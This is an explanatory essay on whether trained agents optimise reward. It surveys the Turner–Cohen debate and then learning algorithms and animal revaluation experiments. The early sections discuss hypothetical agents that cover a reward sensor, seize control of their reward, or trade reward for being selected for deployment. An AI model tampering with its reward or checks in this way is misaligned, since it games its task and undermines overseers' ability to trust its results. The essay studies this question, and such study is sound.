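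The better player uses reward to choose its actions, but it needs little understanding of where reward comes from. It only has to remember which button it pressed last and whether that gave reward, and switch to another if it did not. So these games do not require the hypotheses Cohen describes. His argument requires games varied enough that no short rule of this kind works in most of them.

The policy-gradient robot's policy never receives the reward as an input, so it cannot respond to the reward within a game. Only the training procedure uses the reward. In Cohen's games, by contrast, the policy has to observe the reward or a visible score. Policy-gradient training can produce a policy that uses the reward in this way if the designers include rewards in its observations, because using them then brings more reward.

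Wei Dai described how this might lead to a reward optimiser. An agent that sees its reward as an input might become curious about the number, notice that its own actions affect it, and consider trying to raise it. Training would then favour a version of the agent that decides to try. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner prompted the essay, replied that if the agent never tries this, there is no gradient in that direction. The commenter Vaniver thought the gradient would exist as soon as the agent contained some internal setting for how hard to pursue reward. Pope's reply seems right for an agent with neither the behaviour nor such a setting. Cohen's games make his reply less relevant, because an agent has to act on its observed reward from the start to do well at them.

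When Cohen put his example to the people who objected, they answered that the agent could play as humans do, starting with expectations about what counts as success in a game and revising them for the game at hand. Cohen replied that when reward measures success, looking for what causes success and doing it is the same as deliberately optimising reward. He thinks the agent would not do this only in games, because an agent that has found the strategy effective in new settings should at least consider it elsewhere, and would find that it works there too.

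The first reply is convincing about play inside a game, but the example does not show that the strategy spreads, which is a prediction about generalisation. An agent might learn to look for the source of reward whenever a new game starts and do something else at other times.

Cohen concedes that an agent can get a lot of reward in some settings without trying to. If reward comes from winning at chess, an agent that only tries to win can collect it at a superhuman rate. An agent trying to maximise reward might also consider whether there was some other way to get it. He also expects an agent that has only ever seen chessboards to be strongly biased towards the simple explanation that the world is a chessboard and reward comes from winning. The alternative explanation is far more complex because it has to describe the Earth, a computer that simulates the games and a memory cell that records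 the results.

He doesn't think the concession applies to most advanced agents. Useful work generally involves the real world, and he expects developers to build agents on pretrained models of it. An agent that already knows about computers and memory cells has much less reason to dismiss the longer explanation.

Both sides also cite people as evidence. People play games well, but most do not devote their lives to stimulating their own reward circuitry. Cohen answers that people are not pure reinforcement learners, because many of their desires are innate, such as the attraction adolescents feel before they have any romantic experience. A commenter replies that Cohen misreads his opponents, whose theory also includes hard-coded reward circuits and learning by prediction. If human desires have several sources, the fact that people rarely chase reward is weak evidence of how an agent that learns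 from reward alone would behave.

### The monk and the honest player

One commenter on Cohen's essay agreed that a capable agent would form hypotheses about reward, but denied that it would therefore pursue reward. For example, a monk might work out that a narcotic would feel more rewarding than any meditation, but refuse it because he foresees that taking it would redirect his goals towards the drug.

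The monk is like the cleaning robot with a correct reward prediction on a display, except that he uses the prediction to stay away from the drug.

Cohen replied that he assumes the agent will deliberately model the origin of reward, not just that it could. The commenter answered that the monk does this and still does not seek reward. Cohen also argued that an agent's deeper reasons make no difference. If Edward Snowden tried to enter the White House, we could predict his arrest without knowing why he wanted to go in. Similarly, if an agent is trying to maximise its reward, we can work out what follows whether it values reward for its own sake or for the sake of something else. This is correct for an agent that is trying to maximise its reward, but the monk is not trying to do that.

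Another objection concerned a player who wants a high score, but not one obtained by cheating. In ordinary play, this player looks exactly like a reward maximiser. The two behave differently once they can alter the score directly, unless "reward" means the score the player would have received without cheating.

That score is itself a counterfactual quantity. With the causal model of the reward from the original room, the robot can calculate it as

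E[ R | do(a), do(cloth = 0) ]

This is the reward that action a would bring if nothing covered the sensor. It is 0.8 for cleaning. It is 0 for covering the sensor, because the room stays dirty and an uncovered sensor would register the dust. A robot that maximises this quantity cleans, even though it knows that covering the sensor brings a reward of 1.

The robot with the table cannot make this calculation, because its only figure for covering is the reward it got with the cloth in place. An agent therefore needs a more detailed model to be an honest player by deliberate choice than to be a reward optimiser. It has to represent the sensor and distinguish the ways of getting a good reading that count as doing the task from those that do not. An agent without such a model can also behave honestly, as the robot that imitates human cleaners does, but it does not distinguish cheating from any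 other unfamiliar action.

### Learners that search for reward

In September 2023 Turner added a note that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, including REINFORCE and PPO. REINFORCE uses the formula above almost directly, and PPO is a later method that limits the size of each update. That scope excludes the robots that compare predicted rewards in a table or a model.

From the start, Turner made an exception for AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run in full. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Turner agrees that AIXI would seize control of its reward, but he considers this irrelevant in practice because, as far as he knows, no real training process produces agents that get closer to AIXI as they improve.

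In later comments, Turner extended the exception to programs that search through possible futures and score the endpoints by their reward. He says that if most of a system's skill comes from such a search, the system optimises reward. He does not count AlphaZero, the program that taught itself Go, chess and shogi, as such a system. AlphaZero also searches through possible moves, but it usually stops long before the end of the game and uses a neural network to estimate how good the position is. Turner thinks that whether a system optimises reward probably depends on how much of its computation comes from search while it is running.

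A planning agent's choices can depend on how it scores the outcomes it predicts. Suppose a cleaning robot searches three steps ahead with an accurate model that includes the sensor. If it adds up the rewards the model predicts, it covers the sensor. If it instead uses a network to score the resulting room, it may clean the room and leave the sensor uncovered, because a network trained on rooms where cleanliness and reward always went together may give the clean room a higher score.

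Others think the exception covers most of the systems that matter. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer gwern argued with Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments to settle which ones. Critics of Turner's position argue that AlphaZero plans over a simulation of the game with a built-in reward for winning, and that it optimises this reward however its designers trained it. They add that capable agents will plan, so an argument that leaves out planning covers the less important cases. Some commenters expect even a model-free system to optimise reward if it generalises well enough.

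The argument about model-based learners is strong when the model includes the source of the reward and the agent chooses actions by the rewards it predicts. Such an agent will interfere with its reward whenever it predicts that doing so will bring more reward. A world model alone isn't enough, because the agent may use it to pursue something else, as the monk does.

### Which disagreements are about words

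Some of the dispute disappears once people specify whether they mean that the learning algorithm or the policy is optimising reward. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, recommends distinguishing the target of the learning algorithm from the target of the policy it produces. The policy-gradient algorithm adjusts the policy towards higher expected reward, as the formula shows. Turner's claim is about the policy, which may have another target or none. Philosophers who apply reinforcement learning to people and animals face a similar problem. De Font Reaulx describes opposing demands that reward be simple enough to serve as an innate learning signal and that it also be what the agent tries to achieve.

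The disagreement about AlphaZero is also largely about wording. AlphaZero's model contains a board and the rules, but not a computer or a record of the score, so none of the moves it can evaluate would bring the reward without a win. It would therefore make the same moves whether its goal were winning or the reward for winning.

Agents described as "seeking reward" would not all act the same way. Redwood Research distinguishes an agent that wants the reward for a whole episode from one that wants the return that reinforces its current action. A third kind wants its developers to select it for deployment, and would give up reward for that.

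In a comment on Turner's essay, Charlie Steiner proposed a behavioural test of whether an agent uses a way of getting reward that was out of reach in training. An agent in a small grid world has a simple task to do near its starting point. Later, in another part of the grid, an automatic system sets a pattern of buttons, and the final pattern determines the reward. The system chooses a pattern that reflects whether the agent did the task 99 per cent of the time, and otherwise sets one at random. The agent can walk over and change the buttons itself, but the rule linking patterns to rewards takes some effort to learn.

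If random button presses usually led to a very bad reward, Steiner expected an agent trained purely by gradient descent to do the task and never learn to use the buttons. If random presses did little harm, he expected a sizeable fraction of such agents to learn to use the buttons instead. He thought a sizeable fraction of model-based learners, such as the game-playing program EfficientZero, would learn to use them even when pressing the wrong pattern led to a bad reward.

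Turner said these sounded like predictions he would make. He and Steiner still disagreed about Agent57, a program DeepMind designed to explore difficult Atari games. Steiner expected it to seek out the buttons once it had worked out how to use them. Turner had not studied Agent57, but he expected it not to optimise reward in the cases his essay is about.

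## Simple algorithms that estimate the reward of actions not taken

A program can estimate the reward of an action it did not take from one stored number until the environment changes. What else it has stored then determines whether it can correct the estimate without taking the action again.

A small maze can show these differences, unlike the cleaning robot's room, where each action leads straight to its reward. Going left from the start leads through corridor A to a room with a prize of 10, and going right leads through corridor B to a room with a prize of 5. Taking the prize ends the run, and the next run begins at the start. There is no discounting, and each learner practises until it goes left on nearly every run.

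Two tests change the maze, and each begins from the original version:

- In *reward revaluation*, the prize on the left falls to 0. The experimenter puts the learner directly into that prize room several times, so it discovers the loss there and nowhere else.
- In *transition revaluation*, the prizes stay where they are, but corridor A now leads to the prize of 5 and corridor B to the prize of 10. The experimenter puts the learner into each corridor several times and lets it walk to the end.

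After either change, the learner should go right. It passes if it does so on its next visit to the start, without further practice there. In *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) trace both kinds of test to the psychologist Edward Tolman's experiments with rats in mazes. They stress that passing depends on which quantities the learner stores, not on how fast it learns.

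### Averages and preferences

The cleaning robot with a table uses this rule:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + (R − Q(a)) / N(a)

Q(a) is the average reward of action a so far, R is the new reward, and N(a) is the number of times the learner has taken a, including this time. If rewards drift, programmers replace 1/N(a) with a fixed step size α between 0 and 1, which gives recent rewards more weight.

In the maze, this learner stores a value of 10 for left and 5 for right. It updates each value only after a run that began with that action. Visits that begin in a prize room or a corridor don't change either value, so the learner goes left in both tests.

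The policy-gradient robot from the previous section stores a preference between actions but no average. Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, argue that such learners still need action values. In each update, the learner uses the total reward from a single run as an estimate of the action's value, then discards it. The total matters in the maze because going left earns nothing by itself and the 10 arrives later. But when the learner chooses, it has no estimate for either action, and its preference for left changes only after runs that begin at the start. It too goes left in both tests.

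### When the learner sees what other actions paid

Some learners, like the investor who looks up other shares, see what their untaken actions paid. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell's *regret matching* (2000) uses such information. In its simplest form, the learner keeps one running total per action, its regret for not having taken that action:

Regret(b) = Σ_t [ u_t(b) − u_t(a_t) ]

Here u_t(b) is the reward of action b in round t, and a_t is the action the learner took. If any action has positive regret, the learner picks only among those actions in the next round, each with probability proportional to its regret.

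Suppose the investor holds share X for three weeks, and it gains 2, 1 and 3. Share Y gains 4, 5 and 0, and share Z gains 3, 2 and 2. The regret is 9 − 6 = 3 for Y and 7 − 6 = 1 for Z, so the investor buys Y next with probability 3/4 and Z with probability 1/4.

Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho's *experience-weighted attraction* (1999), a model of how people learn in games, has a setting for how much the payoffs of untaken actions count. Each action has an attraction A, and the learner is more likely to choose actions with higher attractions:

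N_t = ρN_{t−1} + 1

A_t(b) = [ φN_{t−1}A_{t−1}(b) + w_t(b)u_t(b) ] / N_t

The weight w_t(b) is 1 for the action taken and δ, a number between 0 and 1, for the others. When δ = 0, the learner uses only the reward it received, and when δ = 1, it gives the rewards of untaken actions equal weight. N_t measures accumulated experience, while φ and ρ control how quickly old attractions and old experience fade, respectively.

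With φ = 1, ρ = 0, N₀ = 1 and initial attractions of zero, the investor's attractions are 6 for X, 9δ for Y and 7δ for Z. Share Y has a higher attraction than X when δ exceeds 2/3.

A learner that sees the payoff of every action in each round gets a strict counterfactual for that round without a causal model, even for actions it has never tried. But the displayed payoff is correct only if choosing that action would not have changed it. For example, an investor large enough to move the price of a stock by buying it would not have earned the published gain.

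The maze tests don't show the new payoffs for left and right, so regret matching and experience-weighted attraction both go left. Even if the tests showed them, regret matching could be slow to switch. After 100 runs to the left, the regret for right is −500. Once the left prize is 0, each run adds 5, so the regret takes another 100 runs to return to zero. Experience-weighted attraction can switch sooner by discounting old payoffs. With φ = 0.9, ρ = 0 and δ = 1, right overtakes left after seven runs.

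### Estimates from a log of past choices

Often nobody can see what the other actions would have paid, but a log records which actions an earlier policy took and how likely it was to take them. Léon Bottou, Jonas Peters and colleagues (2013), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, use such logs to estimate how a different way of placing advertisements would have performed. For n logged rounds, the basic estimate of a new policy's average reward is

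(1/n) Σ_i [ π(a_i | x_i) / p_i ] r_i

In round i, x_i is what the old policy observed, a_i is the action it took, p_i is its probability of taking that action, and r_i is the reward. The new policy is π. The ratio in brackets, the *importance weight*, makes a round count more if the new policy is more likely than the old one to take that action.

Suppose the cleaning robot has two brushes and has logged four rounds. The designers want to know how it would do if it always used brush 1 on dry floors and brush 2 on greasy ones.

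| Floor | Brush used | Probability of that choice | Reward | Weight | Weight × reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Dry | 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greasy | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greasy | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The estimate is 3.25/4, or about 0.81, even though the old policy never consistently followed the new rule. It is right on average because an action that the old policy took with probability p appears in a fraction p of the rounds, and dividing by p corrects for this.

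The method is unreliable when p is small. If the old policy had used brush 2 in the last row with probability 0.1, the weight would be 10 and the estimate about 2.8, even though no reward exceeds 1. Bottou and colleagues cap large weights to limit such errors, which introduces some bias. If the old policy never took an action, the log contains no data on its reward.

A log of runs from the maze's start gains no new rows after either change, so a learner that relies on the log still goes left.

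### SARSA and Q-learning

The learners so far treat a whole run as one choice. SARSA and Q-learning store an action value for every state and action, and update one after each step. SARSA is named after the state, action, reward, next state and next action it uses in each update.

SARSA: q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α[ r + γq(s′, a′) − q(s, a) ]

Q-learning: q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α[ r + γ max_b q(s′, b) − q(s, a) ]

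The expression in square brackets is the *prediction error*, the gap between the old estimate and a new one that includes the latest step. SARSA bases the new estimate on the action it takes next, while Q-learning uses the best action available. Suppose a state offers two actions worth 10 and 0, and the learner explores by taking the worse action on a tenth of its visits. For an action that leads to that state, SARSA learns an average value of 9 and Q-learning learns 10. Q-learning therefore estimates the value of a policy it isn't following. This difference also affects how the two algorithms respond when people interrupt them.

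With each run, the prize affects the value of an action one step earlier. With α = 0.5 and all values starting at zero, the first run to the left raises only the value of taking the prize. The second run raises the value of walking down corridor A, and the third raises the value of going left at the start.

The same delay makes both algorithms fail reward revaluation. The learner discovers that the left prize is worth 0, but the values for corridor A and for going left are both still 10. If it then goes left repeatedly from the start, the value of going left stays at 10 after one run, then falls to 7.5 after two and 5 after three, which equals the value of going right. In transition revaluation, the learner corrects the values for the corridors but not those at the start, so it goes left again.

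A slightly different learner, which stores a value for each state and knows where its next move leads, passes the second test. After the swap, it values corridor A at 5 and corridor B at 10, looks one step ahead from the start, and goes right. It still fails reward revaluation, because it has not walked down corridor A since the prize got smaller. Russek and colleagues simulated this kind of learner in a larger maze, where a barrier blocked the usual route some distance from the start. It failed because one step of lookahead did not reach the changed part of the maze.

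### The successor representation

The *successor representation* stores where an action leads in the long run separately from what the learner finds there. M(s, a, x) is the expected number of discounted visits to state x after action a in state s, and w(x) is the expected reward collected in x. The action value is

q(s, a) = Σ_x M(s, a, x) w(x)

The learner can estimate w by averaging rewards. To estimate M, it uses a rule like SARSA's, with visits in place of reward:

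M(s, a, x) ← M(s, a, x) + α[ 1(x = s) + γM(s′, a′, x) − M(s, a, x) ]

The term 1(x = s) is 1 if x is the current state and 0 otherwise. After practice in the maze, the row for going left predicts one visit each to the start, corridor A and the left prize room. Multiplying each state's predicted visits by its stored reward and adding the results gives 10.

When the left prize falls to 0, the learner changes one number, w for that room. The value of going left becomes 0 at once, so it goes right. *Reward Bases* gives the reason in matrix form, with r for the rewards of all states and T for the transition probabilities under the current policy, as *Reward Bases* derives:

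V = r + γTr + γ²T²r + … = (I + γT + γ²T² + …)r = Mr

The matrix M does not depend on the rewards, so a learner that has stored M can recompute every value as soon as r changes.

This learner fails when the destinations are swapped. It corrects the rows for the corridors, but the row for going left still predicts a visit to the room with the prize of 10. It can correct that row only by going left again.

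Russek and colleagues found the same pattern in their larger maze. Their agent first explored at random without reward. After they repeatedly placed it at the site of a new prize, it could work out the shortest path there from the starting point without further practice. In the barrier test, it kept heading for the blocked route with every parameter setting they tried. The representation also takes more memory than a table of state values, because a maze with S states requires S² numbers instead of S.

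A version that learns one-step transitions and recomputes M before each choice passes both tests, but it assumes that the learner will keep its old habits in later states. Suppose corridor B has a side door to a cupboard that was always empty, so the learner always walks past it. The experimenter then puts a prize of 20 in the cupboard and places the learner inside to find it. The learner still predicts that it would walk past the door if it went right, so it values going right at 5 and goes left for the 10. A full planner would go right and open the cupboard. Russek and colleagues call this test *policy revaluation*.

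### Dyna

Richard Sutton's *Dyna* combines Q-learning with a world model. The learner records the state and reward that followed each action. Between real steps, it draws state-action pairs from this record and applies the Q-learning update to their recorded results.

After the left prize falls to 0, the record contains everything the learner needs to correct its estimates. Replaying the step from corridor A lowers the value of walking down that corridor, and replaying the step from the start then lowers the value of going left. With α = 1, two replays in this order are enough. In the opposite order, the replay from the start has no effect, because the value for corridor A is still 10. A learner that replays at random needs more samples. If it replays old memories as often as new ones, outdated results will also slow the correction of its estimates.

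In simulations by Russek and colleagues, Dyna passed the reward, transition and policy revaluation tests when it had enough replay, but otherwise failed all three, like ordinary Q-learning. They also simulated an algorithm that uses replay to update a successor representation. It passed policy revaluation after 10,000 replayed samples, and could still pass reward revaluation with too little replay to pass policy revaluation.

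The next table shows which way each learner goes when it first returns to the start of the small maze. The successor representation here is the version with a row for each action.

| Learner | What it stores | Left prize falls to 0 | Destinations swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running averages | Average reward of each action at the start | Left | Left |
| Policy gradient | Preference between actions | Left | Left |
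| Regret matching, experience-weighted attraction | A total or attraction for each action | Left | Left |
| Importance weighting | Log of runs from the start | Left | Left |
| SARSA, Q-learning | Action values in every state | Left | Left |
| State values with one-step lookahead | State values and where the next move leads | Left | Right |
| Successor representation | Expected visits and the reward in each state | Right | Left |
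| Dyna without replay | Action values and a world model | Left | Left |
| Dyna with enough replay | Action values and a world model | Right | Right |
| Full planner | World model and rewards | Right | Right |

Passing one test is weak evidence of planning, because the successor representation passes reward revaluation without simulating any steps when it chooses, and one step of lookahead is enough to pass the swap test if the maze is short. Failing doesn't show that an agent lacks a world model, since Dyna has one and still fails both tests if it has no time to replay.

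### The two-step task

Revaluation tests give only one informative choice after each change. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task that tests for planning over many trials. Each trial begins with a choice between two options, L and R. L leads to a pink state 70 per cent of the time and to a blue state otherwise, and R does the reverse. In either state, the player makes another choice, which may win money. The chances of winning drift slowly, so players have to keep learning.

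Trials with a rare transition distinguish a model-free learner from a planner. Suppose a player chooses L, unexpectedly arrives at blue, and wins. A model-free learner that credits the win to L becomes more likely to choose L again. A planner raises its estimate for blue. If that estimate rises by 0.1, the value of L rises by 0.03 and the value of R by 0.07, so the planner becomes more likely to switch to R. After a common transition, a win makes both learners more likely to repeat their choice.

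Seventeen people each played about 200 trials. On average, wins made them more likely to repeat their opening choice, but the effect depended on whether the transition had been common or rare. Daw and colleagues fitted a model that mixes the values from both kinds of learner, and the median weight was 61 per cent for the model-free values and 39 per cent for the planner's. They concluded that people used both strategies, in proportions that varied from person to person.

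Planning brings almost no benefit in the original task. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated a model-free agent and a planner, each with the best parameters they could find. The model-free agent won on 55.8 per cent of trials and the planner on 55.7 per cent, against 50 per cent for random play. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* reports the same lack of advantage. The task can be used to detect planning, but it gives a learner little incentive to plan.

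### Learners that only look like planners

Akam and colleagues then simulated a version of the task in which planning earns more reward. Common transitions occur 80 per cent of the time, and the agent makes no choice in the coloured states. One of these states gives a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and these probabilities swap from time to time. The planner got a reward on 64.9 per cent of trials and the model-free agent on 59.4 per cent.

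In this version, however, the model-free agent also seemed to take transitions into account, although its updates ignored them. When it strongly preferred one option, that option was usually the better one, which produces more wins after common transitions and more losses after rare ones. Trials with these combinations therefore tended to start with a strong preference, which carried over to the next choice. The false sign of planning disappeared when Akam and colleagues added a term for whether the agent had chosen the better option.

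Two other agents were harder to unmask. One, called *reward-as-cue*, treats the result of the previous trial as its current state. There are four possible results, a win or a loss in pink or in blue, so with two actions it needs eight action values. Ordinary model-free learning leads it to this rule:

| Previous trial | Next choice |
|---|---|
| Win in pink | L |
| Loss in pink | R |
| Win in blue | R |
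| Loss in blue | L |

After a rare transition from L to blue and a win, the agent switches to R, as a planner would, but it does so from habit, without calculating where R leads. While the chances of winning stay fixed, it picks the better option 80 per cent of the time and wins on about 61 per cent of trials, more than the ordinary model-free agent. Over longer stretches, its behaviour differs from a planner's because it responds only to the last trial.

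The *latent-state* agent uses earlier trials to estimate the probability that pink is the better state, updating it by Bayes' rule. Ignoring a small allowance for a swap, a win in pink raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.8, and another raises it to about 0.94. The agent then follows a fixed rule, choosing L if pink is probably better and R if blue is. It won about as often as the planner, and its choices had the same pattern across several trials. Akam and colleagues could tell the two agents apart only by comparing how well each model fitted the choices.

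*The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a remedy, which is to use a version of the task where the common and rare transitions sometimes swap. A fixed rule such as "win in pink, so choose L" then fails half the time in the long run if each arrangement is equally common. To adapt, a learner has to track where each option currently leads, which amounts to learning a small world model.

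Researchers also give language models the task. *CogBench* (2024) uses their responses to the previous trial's state and reward to score how "model-based" their choices are. A high score describes a language model's behaviour but doesn't necessarily mean that it plans, since simulations by Akam and colleagues show that a learned rule about rewards and states can produce the same choices as planning.

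### A network that behaves as if it had a model

In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next in its internal activity. They used an actor-critic algorithm, a model-free method that uses estimated values to adjust a policy. The network received its previous action and reward as inputs.

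In Wang and colleagues' two-step task, the common transition had a probability of 0.75, and the transition probabilities never changed. One coloured state gave a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and the better state varied at random between episodes. After training, they froze the network's weights and tested it on new episodes. It showed the planner's pattern of choices. When they withheld the reward input, it performed at chance.

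Model-free training can therefore produce behaviour that looks model-based, but this does not show that the network plans. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that other interpretations are possible. Because the transitions stayed the same throughout training, a fixed rule like that of the latent-state agent would have been enough to produce the behaviour.

In another of their experiments, a network chooses an arm it has not yet tried in the current episode. Nine of the bandit's eleven arms give a reward of 1, one gives 5, and the eleventh gives between 0.1 and 1. The eleventh arm's reward identifies the arm that gives 5, so a reward of 0.2 means arm 2. The trained network chose the eleventh arm once, although it never gives more than any other arm, and then chose the arm that gives 5. Its total reward over five choices averaged 20.55.

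The network had pressed all these arms in other episodes, and the code never changed, so it could learn from thousands of examples what a payment of 0.2 means. Such knowledge can hurt performance when the structure the network has learned is absent. When Wang and colleagues tested networks on independent arms, those trained on pairs of arms whose chances of paying always added up to 1 did worse than those trained on independent arms.

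Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, propose that the brain's reward system trains the prefrontal cortex in a similar way. This training changes the network's connections to create a second learning algorithm, which runs in the network's activity and can respond to new rewards without further changes to the connections.

### An action unlike any tried before

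Suppose the start of the maze also has a hatch that the learner has never opened. Tables of averages or action values can't estimate its reward, as with any untried action. Importance weighting has no data on the hatch to reweight, the successor representation has no learned prediction of where it leads, and Dyna has no memory of it to replay. A full planner that learned its world model in this maze has no evidence about the hatch either. Regret matching could value the hatch, but only if someone showed the learner what reward it gives.

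A learner can do better if it describes actions by their features. Let x be a list of features, such as "smells of food" or "is lit", and θ a list of weights. The learner predicts a reward of θ · x, the sum of each feature times its weight, and updates the weights after each run:

θ ← θ + α(R − θ · x)x

If the smell of food has accompanied high rewards elsewhere, the algorithm predicts a high reward for opening a hatch that smells of food, even before anyone has opened it. This guess relies on resemblance, so it is wrong if the smell comes from an old wrapper.

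The update changes a weight only when its feature is present. If none of the hatch's features appeared in earlier runs, their weights have never changed, and the prediction is still the one the programmer set. A neural network may predict something different, because it shares weights between inputs in more complicated ways, but past rewards cannot ensure that its prediction is right.

This limit applies to every learner. Suppose two mazes are identical except that opening the hatch gives a reward of 0 in one and 100 in the other. Until the learner opens the hatch, its record is the same in both mazes, so any reward it predicts will be off by at least 50 in one of them, however much computation it uses. To do better, it must open the hatch or get information about hatches from elsewhere.

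## Animals and people as tests of what simple learning can do

Psychologists developed most revaluation tests for animals, whose stored values nobody can inspect. They change something about a reward, then use the animal's next choices to infer what it had learned. The results give a rough measure of how complex an agent must be to make each kind of prediction.

### When an action counts as goal-directed

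Much of this research uses a criterion from the psychologist Anthony Dickinson and his colleagues, who call an action *goal-directed* if it depends on both a belief that the action causes an outcome and the outcome's current value to the animal. A rat's lever-pressing is goal-directed if the rat presses because it believes that pressing brings pellets and it wants pellets now. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* adds that the animal must combine the belief with the value. A rat could know that the lever brings pellets and no longer want them, but still press because it fails to connect these facts.

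Experimenters test the belief half of the criterion by changing the causal relation, for example by delivering pellets just as often when the rat does nothing. They test the value half by making the pellets less attractive while the rat is away from the lever. *Hierarchical Action Control* counts an action as goal-directed only if it responds to both changes.

A simple, model-free learner can pass the test of belief. If it keeps one average reward for pressing and another for waiting, it will press less once waiting brings as much reward as pressing. But it fails the test of value, which is a form of reward revaluation.

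Even a simple learner can pass both tests. Suppose it stores the probability that a press brings a pellet, 0.5, and the value of a pellet, 10. It multiplies them and values a press at 5. If a pellet makes it ill, it changes the 10 to 0, and the value of pressing immediately drops to 0. The learner needs to store what an action produces separately from the value of that outcome, but it doesn't need to simulate a sequence of events.

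### Rats that learned a maze without food

In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze with 14 choice points. One group found food at the end from the first day, another never found any, and the third found none until the eleventh day. *Tell me why* reports that the third group then caught up with the first and became slightly faster. Tolman called this *latent learning*, because the rats had learned about the maze before they had any reason to show it.

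Ordinary Q-learning would not catch up this quickly. Each run carries the effect of the food back by only one choice, so a learner that starts with values of zero needs about two weeks of daily runs before the food affects the first of the 14 choices. A successor representation or a world model would let a learner use what it knows about the food much sooner.

But even the unfed rats improved a little, which *Tell me why* attributes to the small reward of getting out of the maze. A model-free learner could therefore already have had slightly higher values for the correct turns, and the food might have made it act on those differences more consistently. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* also points out that rats may have special mechanisms for geometry, or may simply approach places they associate with food.

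In the Sunburst experiment of 1946, Tolman and his colleagues also tested whether rats could choose well among paths they had never taken. They trained 56 rats to reach food by a long winding path, then blocked that path and offered a fan of new ones. About 36 per cent of the rats chose the path that pointed towards the food. Tolman took this as evidence that rats learn a map, but the only light in the room was a lamp behind the food, so a rat that had learned to walk towards the lamp would choose the same path. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a meta-analysis of the experiment and its successors, found that it replicated poorly and gave little evidence that rats take shortcuts. There is much better evidence that rats learn familiar routes without food than that they can work out new ones.

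### Making the reward worthless

Adams and Dickinson (1981) studied the same question with levers instead of mazes. Their rats pressed a lever for one kind of pellet, sucrose or ordinary food, and received the other kind without having to press. The experimenters then made one kind unpleasant by pairing it with injections of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but received no pellets.

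Rats with an aversion to the pellets they had earned pressed less than rats with an aversion to the free pellets, so the rats must have stored which kind of pellet the lever produced. Illness alone can't explain the difference, because both groups had been ill. The rats also couldn't have learned during the test that pressing now brought something unpleasant, because pressing brought nothing.

When their needs change, rats have to learn by experience what an outcome is now worth to them. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* describes hungry rats that learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for food pellets and the other for a sugar solution. When the experimenters made the rats thirsty instead of hungry, the rats favoured the action that produced the solution only if they had already drunk it while thirsty. This fits a learner that stores a value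 for each outcome and updates that value when it consumes the outcome, rather than a planner that could calculate from its knowledge of thirst and liquids that the solution had become more valuable.

The effect of devaluation can disappear with practice. Adams (1982) gave rats either 100 or 500 rewarded presses before making the sucrose pellets unpleasant. The rats with 100 presses then pressed less, but those with 500 kept pressing. The usual interpretation is that pressing had become a *habit*, a response to the lever that no longer depended on the value of the pellet. Dickinson proposed that a well-trained rat presses so steadily that it rarely experiences what happens when it presses less, so it loses track of how pressing affects the supply of pellets.

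An animal may fail to respond to devaluation because the treatment did not work. *Stimulus control of habits* reports a rat experiment that checked for this. Signals indicated which of two levers would produce sucrose pellets, and the experimenters then gave some of the rats an aversion to the pellets. The aversion had no detectable effect on pressing while presses produced no pellets, but when presses produced pellets again, the rats with the aversion pressed less than the others. The treatment had therefore worked, but it affected pressing only once the rats encountered the pellets again, as expected if they were choosing from a table of action values.

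Whether practice alone produces habits in people is less certain. Elizabeth Tricomi, Bernard Balleine and John O'Doherty (2009) reported that it did, but Sanne de Wit and colleagues (2018) failed to produce the effect in five attempts.

### Rewards that monkeys and rats missed

To use regret matching, an agent must know what reward the other actions would have given. Benjamin Hayden, John Pearson and Michael Platt (2009) gave monkeys this information in a game with eight white squares arranged in a circle. Each square hid an amount of juice. The monkey picked one and received its juice, and the experimenters then revealed what the other squares had contained. The best prize stayed in the same place 60 per cent of the time and otherwise moved to a neighbouring square.

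A monkey that always picked the square where it last saw the prize would find it 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent if it picked at random. The monkeys learned part of this pattern. *Monkeys found to wonder what might have been* (2009) reports that they chose squares next to potential high-value ones 37.7 per cent of the time, and squares next to low-value ones 16.7 per cent of the time. Duke Health adds that the larger the prize a monkey had missed, the more likely it was to switch to a new square.

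Neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the front of the brain that monitors the results of actions, responded to missed rewards in much the same way as to real ones. *Neurons in Anterior Cingulate Cortex Multiplex Information about Reward and Action* (Hayden and Platt, 2010) reports recordings from two monkeys playing an eight-square game, in which most of the neurons carried information about both the reward and the action. Recordings alone don't show that the brain uses such signals. When researchers disrupted the region with ultrasound in a separate experiment, monkeys became worse at adjusting their behaviour based on the values of options they had not chosen.

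Hayden described his results as the first evidence that monkeys have "would-have" thoughts. The game doesn't require such thoughts, because the monkeys see the prizes they missed. A model-free learner that treats the last position of the best prize as its state would need 64 action values, eight for each position, and would not have to imagine anything. His neural data show that missed rewards influence learning, as they do in experience-weighted attraction when δ is above 0.

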